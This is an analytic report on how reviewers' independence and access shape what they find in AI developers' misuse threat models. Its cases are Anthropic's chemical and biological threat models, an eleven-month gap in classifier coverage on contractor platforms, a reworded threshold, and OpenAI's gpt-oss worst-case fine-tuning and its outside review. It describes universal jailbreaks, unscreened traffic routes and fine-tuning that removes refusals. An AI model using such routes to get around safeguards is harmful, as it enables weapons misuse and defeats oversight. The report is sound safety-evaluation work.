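# How Independence and Access Affect What Reviewers Find in AI Developers' Misuse Threat Models

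## What a misuse threat model is and who is asked to challenge it

A misuse threat model is an AI developer's account of who might use its model to cause serious harm, by what steps, and what would stop them. These harms are mainly attacks with chemical or biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic base release decisions partly on their threat models. A company can argue for release if it believes that its model cannot supply the skill an attacker lacks, or that its filters would catch the attempt. If that belief is wrong, the argument may fail without anyone in the company noticing.

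Outsiders rarely see a developer's whole threat model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that developers already withhold details of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat models because criminals and states could misuse them. The public therefore gets the conclusion and a less detailed version of the reasoning. A challenger is any person or body, inside or outside the company, that critiques the threat model. Challengers vary widely in how much of the reasoning they can read.

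### The chain of assumptions

Written out in full, a misuse threat model has six links, and a critic could dispute any of them:

- The actor. Someone wants to cause the harm: a lone novice, an organised group, a state programme.
- Resources. The actor has some amount of money, time, equipment and assistance.
- The missing skill. There is something the actor cannot do now, and it stands between those resources and the harm.
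- Help from the model. The model either supplies that skill better than a search engine or a textbook would, or it does not.
- Safeguards. Refusals, account bans and safeguard classifiers (automated filters that block or flag harmful exchanges) keep the actor from getting the help.
- Remaining obstacles. Even with the help, the actor must still buy materials, get the practical work right and avoid the police.

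Identifying the right missing skill matters a great deal. Suppose a developer decides that novices lack written instructions, when they actually lack hands-on laboratory practice. The developer will then test whether the model writes good instructions, and the result may be accurate but of little use for judging the danger. More tests of the same kind would not expose the mistake. A developer can also make the opposite error and treat a model as dangerous because it helps with something that was never the obstacle.

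*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, describes human uplift studies, which directly measure whether people do a task meaningfully better with an AI system than with the status quo, such as an internet search. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a different method, which the company used for two of its 2025 releases, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave a panel of subject-matter experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, harmful or not. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios from start to finish and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a less experienced novice. In OpenAI's description, no novices took part, so the experts were estimating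 how much the model would help them.

Both methods depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test. A tester who prompts the model badly will conclude that it cannot help, and the developer will use that conclusion in the threat model.

### Attacking the assumptions and attacking the model

A red cell is a group whose job is to attack the assumptions of a plan or assessment, on paper or by test. This is broader than "red teaming" as AI companies use the term. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes red-team testing as adversarial probing of AI systems to find vulnerabilities, which in practice means trying to make the model misbehave. The broader sense comes from defence, where the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) describes a red team as challenging an organisation's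 own plans, programmes and assumptions, and uses "blue" for the owner of whatever the team challenges.

Testers and red cells find different problems in the same safeguard. A tester asks whether a clever prompt gets past the classifier. A red cell would also ask whether an attacker has to go through the classifier at all, and whether the attacker could split the work into harmless-looking questions. It would also ask why the developer assumed a lone novice when a small team with a trained biologist might be more likely.

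Most outside work on AI models is closer to testing a developer's claims than to challenging its threat model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a risk assessment in which internal teams examine the model's capabilities and then the mitigations, while third parties confirm claims, add methodological independence and supply expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also presents outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and mitigations. An evaluator in this role starts from the claim the developer chose to make. It can usefully find that the claim is false, but it has no particular reason to ask whether the developer should have made a different one.

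Testing a model and challenging a threat model's assumptions can overlap. OpenAI's biology panel tested a model and also challenged an assumption, since the experts wrote their own scenarios, although OpenAI had already decided that the question was about novices. Methodology review, in which outsiders critique the developer's tests and reasoning without running new tests, is closer to a red cell. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, its openly downloadable model, reasoning that few organisations outside the major laboratories could repeat the experiments.

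### Four kinds of challenger

Internal teams are closest to the evidence. One example is an internal audit function, which has some operational independence from the product teams whose work it checks. Brundage and colleagues do not consider such units independent enough to give credible assurance on their own. They argue that safety teams face commercial pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early, and that close-knit groups tend to dismiss their own doubts.

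The two government testing institutes that matter most for AI misuse are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, their work on capability assessments and biological-misuse safeguards led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI has reasons to speak well of a government partner, but it is also admitting that its safeguards had room for improvement.

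Contracted evaluators work, paid or unpaid, under an agreement with the developer. The security firm Irregular, for example, assessed GPT-5's ability to carry out cyberattacks and published its findings after OpenAI reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy.

Academics and other outsiders have only public evidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) relied largely on such evidence in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They read the companies' published evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They acknowledge that their method could miss access that companies give evaluators but that no public document mentions.

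### What independence consists of

A challenger is fully independent if the developer does not select them, pay them, set their scope, have them report to it or control what they publish, and if they have no personal or financial ties to it. A challenger may meet only some of these conditions, so readers learn little when a company's report calls one "independent" without saying which ones are met.

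The selection and payment of assessors raise the same concern about independence. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline it. No payment depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues endorse that rule but think it insufficient, because an assessor may still suspect that the next contract, or continued access, depends on a favourable finding. They add that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that AI companies would pay into. This would make assessors less dependent on a single client, though the industry would still be paying for their work.

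Limits on an evaluator's scope are easy to overlook. A developer may let an evaluator choose its own methods, as OpenAI says it does for independent evaluations, but still decide which risk the evaluator examines and which version of the model it gets. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and to widen the inquiry in response to what they find.

Who receives the findings also matters. An internal team that reports to the head of the product under review is in a weaker position than one that reports to the board, even if the same people do the same work. For outside audits, Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full text to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted version to everyone else.

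A developer can control what the public learns through publication review, which is its right to read, and sometimes approve, a reviewer's text before it appears. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, which is more than most companies have done. The terms are strict. The assessor must submit any publication for written approval, and confidential information includes the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpted approval clause does not specify the grounds on which the company may refuse.

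Personal ties are a problem in a field this small, because many of the people competent to examine a leading AI company used to work at one or hold shares in one. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and requiring other team members to disclose any they hold.

A challenger is captured when it comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it is meant to challenge. This can happen over time, whatever the contract says. The Defense Science Board recognised a self-inflicted form, in which the red team tries to work out what its sponsor really wants to hear, even without any pressure to do so. The Board also warned of the opposite failure, in which a red team stays so far from the blue team and the decision that it becomes one more critic on the sidelines. The Board thought that managing the trade-off between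 independence and contact was a large part of making red teams work.

### The access ladder

Access is what a challenger may see or use. From the least privileged to the most, the rungs run roughly as follows.

| Rung | What a challenger can check with it |
|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the published argument hangs together, and which assumptions it leaves out |
| Unredacted reports | The full chain, including the missing skill and the route to harm |
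| Staff interviews | Whether people do what the paperwork describes |
| Models without safeguards | How much help the model gives when nothing blocks it |
| Usage records | What real users ask for, and how much of their traffic the filters screen |
| Classified intelligence | Whether actors with the assumed aims, money and skills exist |

Every rung above the lowest involves non-public evidence, which a developer or government shows a reviewer but does not publish. The ladder is a simplification, because an evaluator can have access to a model with no safeguards but never see any of the related threat model, and a reader of the unredacted report may never use the model.

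Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it, and time, then combine the three into levels. Access Level 1 is "black-box" use, in which the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, but it includes helpful-only versions and the ability to switch the classifiers on and off. Level 2 adds partial ("grey-box") access, which allows further training of the model on the evaluator's own data and shows the probabilities behind each output and the classifiers' responses. Level 3 adds access to the model's internal workings ("white-box"), full internal test reports, the thresholds at which filters trigger, and more than 20 business days to use it all. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged Level 2 clearly within reach for the leading companies and knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

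They argue that the dimensions do not substitute for one another. Extensive documentation is of little use to a reviewer who has four days to read it. At the lowest level of access, a company may offer only an assurance. For example, OpenAI attested to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR could not verify this from the attestation.

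The main objection to deeper access is the risk of leaks. An evaluator who can study a classifier closely learns how to get around it, and one who works for several companies may carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls and non-disclosure agreements can manage most of this risk. They are probably right about the leaks, but a non-disclosure agreement also limits what evaluators can publish.

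### An invented example: the unscreened tenth

The following numbers are invented, though Anthropic has had a real gap in its classifier coverage.

A developer might write in its threat model that classifiers screen all traffic and catch 95% of harmful attempts, so 50 of every 1,000 get through. But if 10% of traffic never reaches the classifiers, perhaps because one group of customers connects by an older route, and harmful attempts are spread evenly, then 100 of the 1,000 arrive unscreened and succeed. The classifiers miss 5% of the other 900, which is 45, so 145 get through in total, nearly three times the developer's figure.

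If *u* is the share of attempts that goes unscreened and *c* is the classifier's catch rate, the fraction that gets through is *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*). Improving the classifier helps little once *u* is large. If 10% of 1,000 attempts are unscreened, 109 still succeed at a catch rate of 99%. Even that figure is optimistic because it assumes attempts are spread evenly, while attackers who learn of the unscreened route will move to it. If half of the attempts go that way, 525 succeed at a catch rate of 95%.

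An outsider who reads the public documents sees "95%" and has no reason to doubt it. The outsider might find an unfiltered route by trying every route open to ordinary customers, but that would prove only that the route exists, not how much traffic uses it.

A contracted evaluator could work carefully and still make matters worse. If it sends 1,000 harmful prompts through the connection the developer has set up and 50 succeed, it will correctly confirm the 95% block rate even though the threat model is wrong. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an evaluator tests one component and treats the result as a verdict on the whole. The lowest of their assurance levels, an audit lasting weeks to a few months, cannot detect gaps between documentation and actual practice, but the next level can in the areas it examines. More model access would not settle the matter either, because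 Charnock and colleagues do not list records of real usage in any of their three access levels.

Government institutes have a somewhat better chance of finding gaps in a developer's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI details of how their safeguards fit together, along with known vulnerabilities and classifier scores. Those details might reveal a route that bypasses the filter, but the institute would still have to ask the developer how much traffic takes that route. Classified intelligence would not supply the figure, because it concerns attackers rather than the company's internal systems. A reviewer outside government could ask the same question if they had the unredacted report and an hour with the right engineer.

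The internal team can take a week of requests and subtract those that carry a classifier verdict. But somebody has to think of running the query, and perhaps nobody will in a company where everyone believes that coverage is complete. If the team does run it, it reports the 10% figure to management, which decides whether to tell anyone outside the company.

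## Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons threat model, examined from inside and outside

A gap in Anthropic's classifier coverage lasted about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), the first of its periodic assessments of catastrophic risk, in February 2026, while the gap was still open. In it, the company argued that its Claude models added very little to the danger of an attack with known chemical or biological weapons, largely because classifiers hindered attackers. The company corrected that assessment six months later.

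### Two threat models

Anthropic divides the threat by type of weapon. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for individuals or small groups with perhaps an undergraduate science degree. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did, developed by moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic left radiological and nuclear weapons out of the analysis because getting the materials is a bigger obstacle for those attackers than lack of knowledge.

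| | CB-1, known weapons | CB-2, novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What the model would add | Expert guidance for a novice | Something like a team of world-class specialists |
| Why Anthropic thought the risk small | Safeguards block the help | The models are not capable enough |
| Rating in February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Rating in August 2026 | Low, with February's rating also changed to low | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

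Anthropic conceded in February that its stronger models might already give novices significant help, so the CB-1 rating depended on the safeguards. A challenger would have to find a way through or around the classifiers to overturn it. The CB-2 rating depended on what the models could not do, and a challenger would need biologists and a model to test to overturn that one.

Anthropic's central assumption for CB-1 is that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon is long and complicated. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards on nearly every relevant question, and especially those that leave the quality of the answers intact. It worries much less about jailbreaks that work only briefly. Anthropic admitted that it could not be confident in this assumption, since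 an attacker might get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out alone. The February evidence also does not rule out an objection by the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that a single good answer could be enough for an attacker who is stuck on one particular point.

The most direct CB-1 evidence was a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25%, while those with Claude Opus 4, its safeguards removed, scored 63% ± 13 points. That is 2.53 times the control score, below the threshold of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set for its stronger ASL-3 protections, but the top of the error range is about three times, which is above it. Every participant also made critical mistakes, but Anthropic still applied the ASL-3 protections.

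Anthropic did not repeat the trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. It reserves these expensive trials for weaker models, where the result could decide which protections apply. This is a sensible use of money, but it left the company with no direct measure of how much its best model would help a novice.

Some customers have permission to use the models without classifiers. In February Anthropic listed a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, security-cleared American officials on classified networks, and a few hundred other users. It vetted these cases by hand and regularly sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. A reader would reasonably conclude that Anthropic knew who was using its models without classifiers.

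For CB-2, Anthropic said it had not yet worked out in detail what kind of AI help would matter most. Several of its automated tests were not reassuring. For example, Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on SecureBio's questions about creative biological engineering, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates. The case for low risk relied instead on people's judgement of the model's work. PhD-level experts who used it to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus made an average of 5.6 critical errors, and expert testers found it fast and broad but lacking in original ideas.

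In February Anthropic also described a CB-2 catastrophe as a series of unlikely events in which someone attempts to build such a weapon, succeeds, and then uses or accidentally releases it. In August, according to thezvi, Anthropic gave each threat actor a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5–20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The totals thezvi quotes run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which fits if Anthropic assumed about ten actors.

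He thinks the inputs are too low, especially the chance of accidental release, and points out that Anthropic itself cites credible evidence of secret weapons programmes. If some of those programmes are already trying, the first number is badly wrong for them. An outsider can do this arithmetic from public documents, but would need classified intelligence to check how many programmes exist and what their aims are.

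### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic pays outside vendors whose contractors talk to its models and rate the answers, on what it calls human feedback platforms. From May 2025, when it first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from these platforms. Anthropic disclosed this gap in its second Risk Report, on 14 August 2026, and the fullest account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations.

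The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking and turned off the logging of anything they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. The vendors did the vetting, and many had no screening that could stop even a CB-1 attacker. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

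Anthropic later wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". There were 50,000 contractors, five times the number of exemptions Anthropic had allowed the life sciences company. In a February footnote, Anthropic had said it would treat a classifier outage that let harmful queries through as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is available. It expected such outages to be rare. It had earlier predicted that effective public jailbreaks would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. For the contractors, the outage lasted every day for eleven months. Anthropic had also written in February that publicly known jailbreaks defeat the trained refusals of most AI models when no classifier is in place.

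To check for misuse, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

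The check is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts, where Anthropic thought an attacker might hide. Someone who had taken a red-teaming job to get access to the model would have left transcripts in this set of 378. If staff drew their 30 from it, they read about 8%, and their sample had roughly a one in thirteen chance of including any single malicious conversation. With ten such conversations, the chance of including at least one would still have been only about 57%. Reading the full set would have meant 348 more transcripts, a small number for a company assessing the risk of a pandemic weapon.

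Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the document's security content, gives the same reasoning, that meaningful help with a weapon would take repeated contact over weeks. This may well be right, but it depends on the assumption about time that Anthropic had said in February it could not be confident in.

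Anthropic retroactively raised its February CB-1 rating from "very low" to "low", and it now considers other gaps of this kind more likely. It was slow to make the correction. In April 2026, the month the gap closed, Anthropic published a system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card, records that Anthropic judged the model to have probably crossed CB-1 and still called the risk very low but not negligible.

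None of these accounts explains who discovered the gap or how, but an outside tip may have contributed. Also in April, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw on the same platforms to get a key to models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Investigating the stolen key could easily have led staff to the larger gap, but nothing published confirms that it did. If it did, the outsider deserves part of the credit for a discovery that looks internal.

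### Why the people with the most access missed it

For eleven months, Anthropic's staff did not find the problem, or at least did not fix it, even though they could read the raw transcripts and inspect the setting that disabled the classifiers. The access ladder suggests that insiders should find the most, since they have nearly all the access it describes.

The fault went unnoticed partly because, with logging off, the contractor platforms produced no biological alerts and so looked the same as platforms where nobody asks dangerous questions. Anthropic's consistency tests would very probably have caught the fault the first time someone ran them on a contractor platform, but they covered the places where customers reach the models. The people who chose what to test and the people who wrote the risk report seem to have shared a picture of the company's exposure that left out contractors. When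 Anthropic introduced the safeguards in May 2025, it predicted that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect", but that general expectation did not lead anyone to this fault.

Outside testers worked on the classifiers throughout the same period. Anthropic's bug bounty programme averaged more than 100 active hackers a month and paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The hackers used special accounts and worked on eight harmful biology questions that Anthropic had chosen and that its classifiers would normally block. This let them show that a classifier was weak, but they had no way to learn that the contractors had no classifier. On thezvi's reading of the August report, the UK AI Security Institute seems to be much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A better jailbreak would not have exposed the missing classifiers either, because the contractors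 did not need a jailbreak.

The contractors were closest to the fault. Any contractor who asked a dangerous biology question and got a useful answer had seen evidence of it. But they probably had no way of knowing that a classifier should have blocked the answer, and none of them had the job of assessing Anthropic's threat model. So access alone was not enough to find the fault. Someone also had to ask which routes to the model the classifiers did not cover and check the answer against the systems.

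Insiders do have some advantages. Once somebody at Anthropic knew where to look, only the company could count and search the exchanges. Usage records can also expose real attempts at misuse. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report with cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, five of them involved researchers using Claude for advanced biology that could have aided weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to governments and other AI companies. No outside reviewer could have found those users. They were also trained researchers, unlike the novice at the centre of CB-1, which is a reason to ask whether Anthropic has the right attacker in mind.

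### SecureBio as adviser and reviewer

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has been involved in Anthropic's threat model for some time. Anthropic consulted SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte when forming the views in the February report. SecureBio also supplied several of the tests, including the creative biology questions and a virology exam with images, and helped build longer tasks on obtaining pathogens.

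SecureBio also works with AI companies other than Anthropic. In *SecureBio AI*, an account of the group's 2025 work, two of its leaders, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), report that it licenses its tests to several leading AI companies, assesses models before release and has supplied lists of dangerous topics for companies to filter out of training data. They also report funding from both philanthropy and industry, including a multi-year grant from the funder Coefficient Giving and several grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio also has a contract with CAISI and is involved in another with the European Union's AI Office.

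SecureBio has also written a report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. Other outside reviewers cite it when they say that a third party should be able to see all the non-public data behind a risk finding, ask the company follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. We have not found the report itself, so we don't know which edition it covered, whether SecureBio had that much access or was recommending it, or what it concluded. Mueller and Donoughe do not mention SecureBio's report, which is unsurprising because their review covers 2025 and is dated one week before Anthropic's February policy took effect.

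Even without the text, SecureBio's position raises two problems. A SecureBio reviewer would be judging a threat model that SecureBio had advised on, using results from tests that SecureBio had written. The reviewer would be well placed to notice if Anthropic had misread a virology score, but could easily miss that the score was the wrong thing to measure. SecureBio's income also depends partly on companies continuing to buy such tests.

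The other problem is that full access to the evidence behind a rating does not show a reviewer what the company never considered. In February, the evidence behind the CB-1 rating did not cover the contractor platforms, so a reviewer could have read all of it and found the argument sound. The follow-up questions would have mattered more, but only if the reviewer had asked who could reach the models without a classifier and how Anthropic knew.

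### The view from public evidence

In September 2026, outside reviewers working only from Anthropic's published material assessed the company's finding that a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. They agreed that it probably had not. Anthropic held its judgement "with some uncertainty" and gave the related public model, Claude Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

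The reviewers' main criticism was that most of the case depended on the opinions of a few experts, who judged that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons, so replacing one of them could change the result. The reviewers also noted that Anthropic appeared to have introduced no new automated CB-2 test since late May.

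The reviewers found a more specific problem in one of the automated tests, on modelling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants were told to spend two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the units of text by which AI companies price usage. A million tokens cost about $50 at the public price of Fable 5.1, while the reviewers put a suitable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Since models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, the test may have understated what Mythos 5.1 could do. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget or show how the score changes as the budget grows.

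Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, while a small panel of experts could make it look safer or more dangerous. The reviewers could not rerun the test to see how much the budget mattered. They spotted the problem because Anthropic had published the test conditions, and they could not have found it from the score alone.

A reviewer with no access can also question Anthropic's reliance on the model's poor strategic judgement. The CB-2 attacker is a team with experts behind it, and those experts could supply the judgement themselves. A model that produces fifty ideas, most of them bad, is more useful to people who can discard the bad ones. Writing about the August report, thezvi makes the related point that an attacker may lack a specific piece of knowledge rather than a strategy. Anthropic could answer that its experts were the people best able to sort good ideas from bad and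 still found few original ones. The strength of that answer again depends on how many experts there were.

The reviewers were most troubled that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of the model for chemical and biological weapons risks. It had given outsiders a near-final version to examine other risks, including METR for automated AI research. Agreement from reviewers who had only public evidence is a weak substitute, because they could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its reported results but had to take the results themselves on trust.

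### The new wording of CB-2

Anthropic changed what counts as crossing the CB-2 threshold before Mythos 5.1 existed. In February, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors create and deploy novel weapons of catastrophic power. Under the new wording, as The Next Web reports it, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The change log of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk, dates the revision to 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The stated purpose was to track the threat model of concern more closely.

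Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic (2026) published the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable model than the one it had assessed in February. By August the company was saying that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" is very close to "significantly help". Anthropic would have found it very hard to argue under the old wording that its models were still below the threshold.

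There is a reasonable case for the change. Almost any good research assistant significantly helps a team of biologists. In the same February report that found Opus 4.6 below CB-2, expert testers had already described it as a force multiplier for the speed and breadth of research. If a model can cross a threshold through ordinary usefulness, crossing it is not much evidence about weapons. Anthropic also worried that having to block every use that might contribute to a novel weapon would harm medicine and biology.

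But the new wording may leave out too much. A model that made four specialists work three times as fast, without replacing any of them, might not count, even if the extra speed turned a failing weapons programme into a successful one. The September reviewers understood Anthropic's assessment to cover meaningful acceleration of experts as well as substitution, so the company may be applying the threshold more broadly than its wording suggests. In thezvi's view, substitution is a reasonable main scenario, but he objects to looking at nothing else. He also argues that thresholds are useful only as commitments made in advance, and that a company should need a much stronger reason to loosen one when a release is pending.

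Anthropic stood to gain from changing the threshold. In February it recommended that any developer whose models crossed CB-2 show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak or steal them. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic's protections against theft still don't cover state attackers with the most advanced methods, and Anthropic believes no leading developer can stop them. Crossing CB-2 would therefore have been awkward, although the recommendations were for the whole industry and Anthropic already had broad biological classifiers in place. This doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid the consequences.

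Staff were in the best position to challenge the change before it took effect, because they could have known how Mythos 5 was performing and could have read drafts of the new wording. Whether any of them objected is not public. Paid advisers such as SecureBio had the expertise to judge whether substitution was the right test, if Anthropic asked them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review of the Risk Reports but had not done so for the August edition.

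Outsiders could see the change because Anthropic publishes marked-up versions of its policy, but they could not tell whether the Mythos 5 results had prompted it. The September reviewers did not address the question, and measured Mythos 5.1 against Anthropic's rewritten threshold. The objection came from thezvi, who had access only to the published documents and no part in choosing the threshold.

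## The outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss misuse tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download open-weight models, run them on their own machines and train them further, so most of the safeguards in an ordinary threat model no longer apply. Users can run gpt-oss without a classifier screening their use, and OpenAI has no accounts to ban and cannot withdraw the models if they prove dangerous. OpenAI trained the models to refuse harmful requests, but a technically skilled user can train them to stop refusing.

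OpenAI therefore had to ask whether a malicious actor could retrain gpt-oss to reach the "High" threshold in biology, chemistry or cyber, even though OpenAI's tests put the model below High as released. The threshold comes from the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risk. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. The worry was realistic because in July OpenAI had treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

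*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI took the role of an attacker. The company trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. It compared the results with other companies' open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had judged to be below High. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four in-house biology tests and scored lower on the other three. The cyber version barely improved. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either area.

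Three outside parties reviewed the method: METR, which has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports; SecureBio; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who studies whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. Only METR seems to have published its own account of the review.

### Why OpenAI chose a methodology review

OpenAI divides most of its outside testing into three forms. In independent evaluations, outside laboratories apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these covered long autonomous tasks, deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. OpenAI gave some evaluators versions with fewer safeguards or let them read the model's written reasoning. In expert probing, specialists test the model on their own scenarios, as the biology panel did. The third form is methodology review, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

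Few outside organisations could have matched OpenAI's retraining, so OpenAI thought reviewers' time would be better spent finding faults in its attempt than making a weaker one, which would show little about what a strong attacker could do. This is a good argument, but it applies only to the training. Testing a model that OpenAI has already retrained takes far fewer resources, and SecureBio did test one. METR does not list model access among the materials it received, and the resources needed for training do not explain why.

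The Frontier Model Forum describes methodology review as working within the developer's framework. A reviewer can point out that a test measures general biology knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon, but cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test. The Forum distinguishes this from holistic review, which covers the whole argument from the evidence to the decision and requires the developer to reveal its thresholds. Because the gpt-oss review was a methodology review, OpenAI did not have to reveal its thresholds, though the reviewers could still question its assumptions about the attacker.

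### How the review ran

OpenAI first gave METR and the other reviewers an early draft of the research paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The results in the draft and the transcripts came from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model on which the company had tried out its method. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the reviewers' recommendations, so the reviewers could still influence the design. The Forum recommends early review for this reason. The drawback was that METR based its recommendations on another model's behaviour, though it later read the published results for gpt-oss.

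The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarifications. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical report released with the models, the meeting was a one-hour question-and-answer session. The whole process took several weeks.

OpenAI also told the reviewers what they could recommend. According to METR, recommendations had to concern drawing out more dangerous capability or adding evaluations, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the rules also covered mitigations.

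The time limit makes sense because a company preparing a launch has little use for a proposal that would take a year. But it excluded some of the most informative evidence. The High threshold in biology depends on what novices can do with a model's help, while OpenAI's tests scored the model's answers, mostly to harmless questions that stood in for steps in making a weapon. A controlled trial with novices would test their abilities more directly. It would be very hard to recruit participants, run the trial and grade the results in 14 business days, so a reviewer who thought such a trial essential would have had trouble recommending it.

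### METR's 17 recommendations

METR submitted 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. After reading the published paper, it counted what OpenAI had done:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent: implemented / made | All: implemented / made |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's capabilities | 4 / 4 | 5 / 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 / 1 | 2 / 6 |
| Mitigations | none made | 0 / 1 |
| Other information | 0 / 1, partly addressed | 1 / 3 |
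| Total | 5 / 6 | 8 / 17 |

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure and explain how to correct it. METR noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's other three biology tests. ProtocolQA was therefore the main evidence that a model of this strength was still below High, and an error in that test could have changed the conclusion.

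METR asked OpenAI to check the test's robustness and to train the model on material more like the test. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also added the training material, and the retrained gpt-oss still fell short of the experts. In response to the reviewers, OpenAI built a second troubleshooting test from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online. The best model, o3, scored below the 80th-percentile expert on that test too.

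Of the recommended changes, the correction lowered the scores, while the extra training could have raised them past the expert baseline. The review left OpenAI with a stronger case for release. A fair test should strengthen a true claim, so this outcome doesn't mean the reviewers were too gentle.

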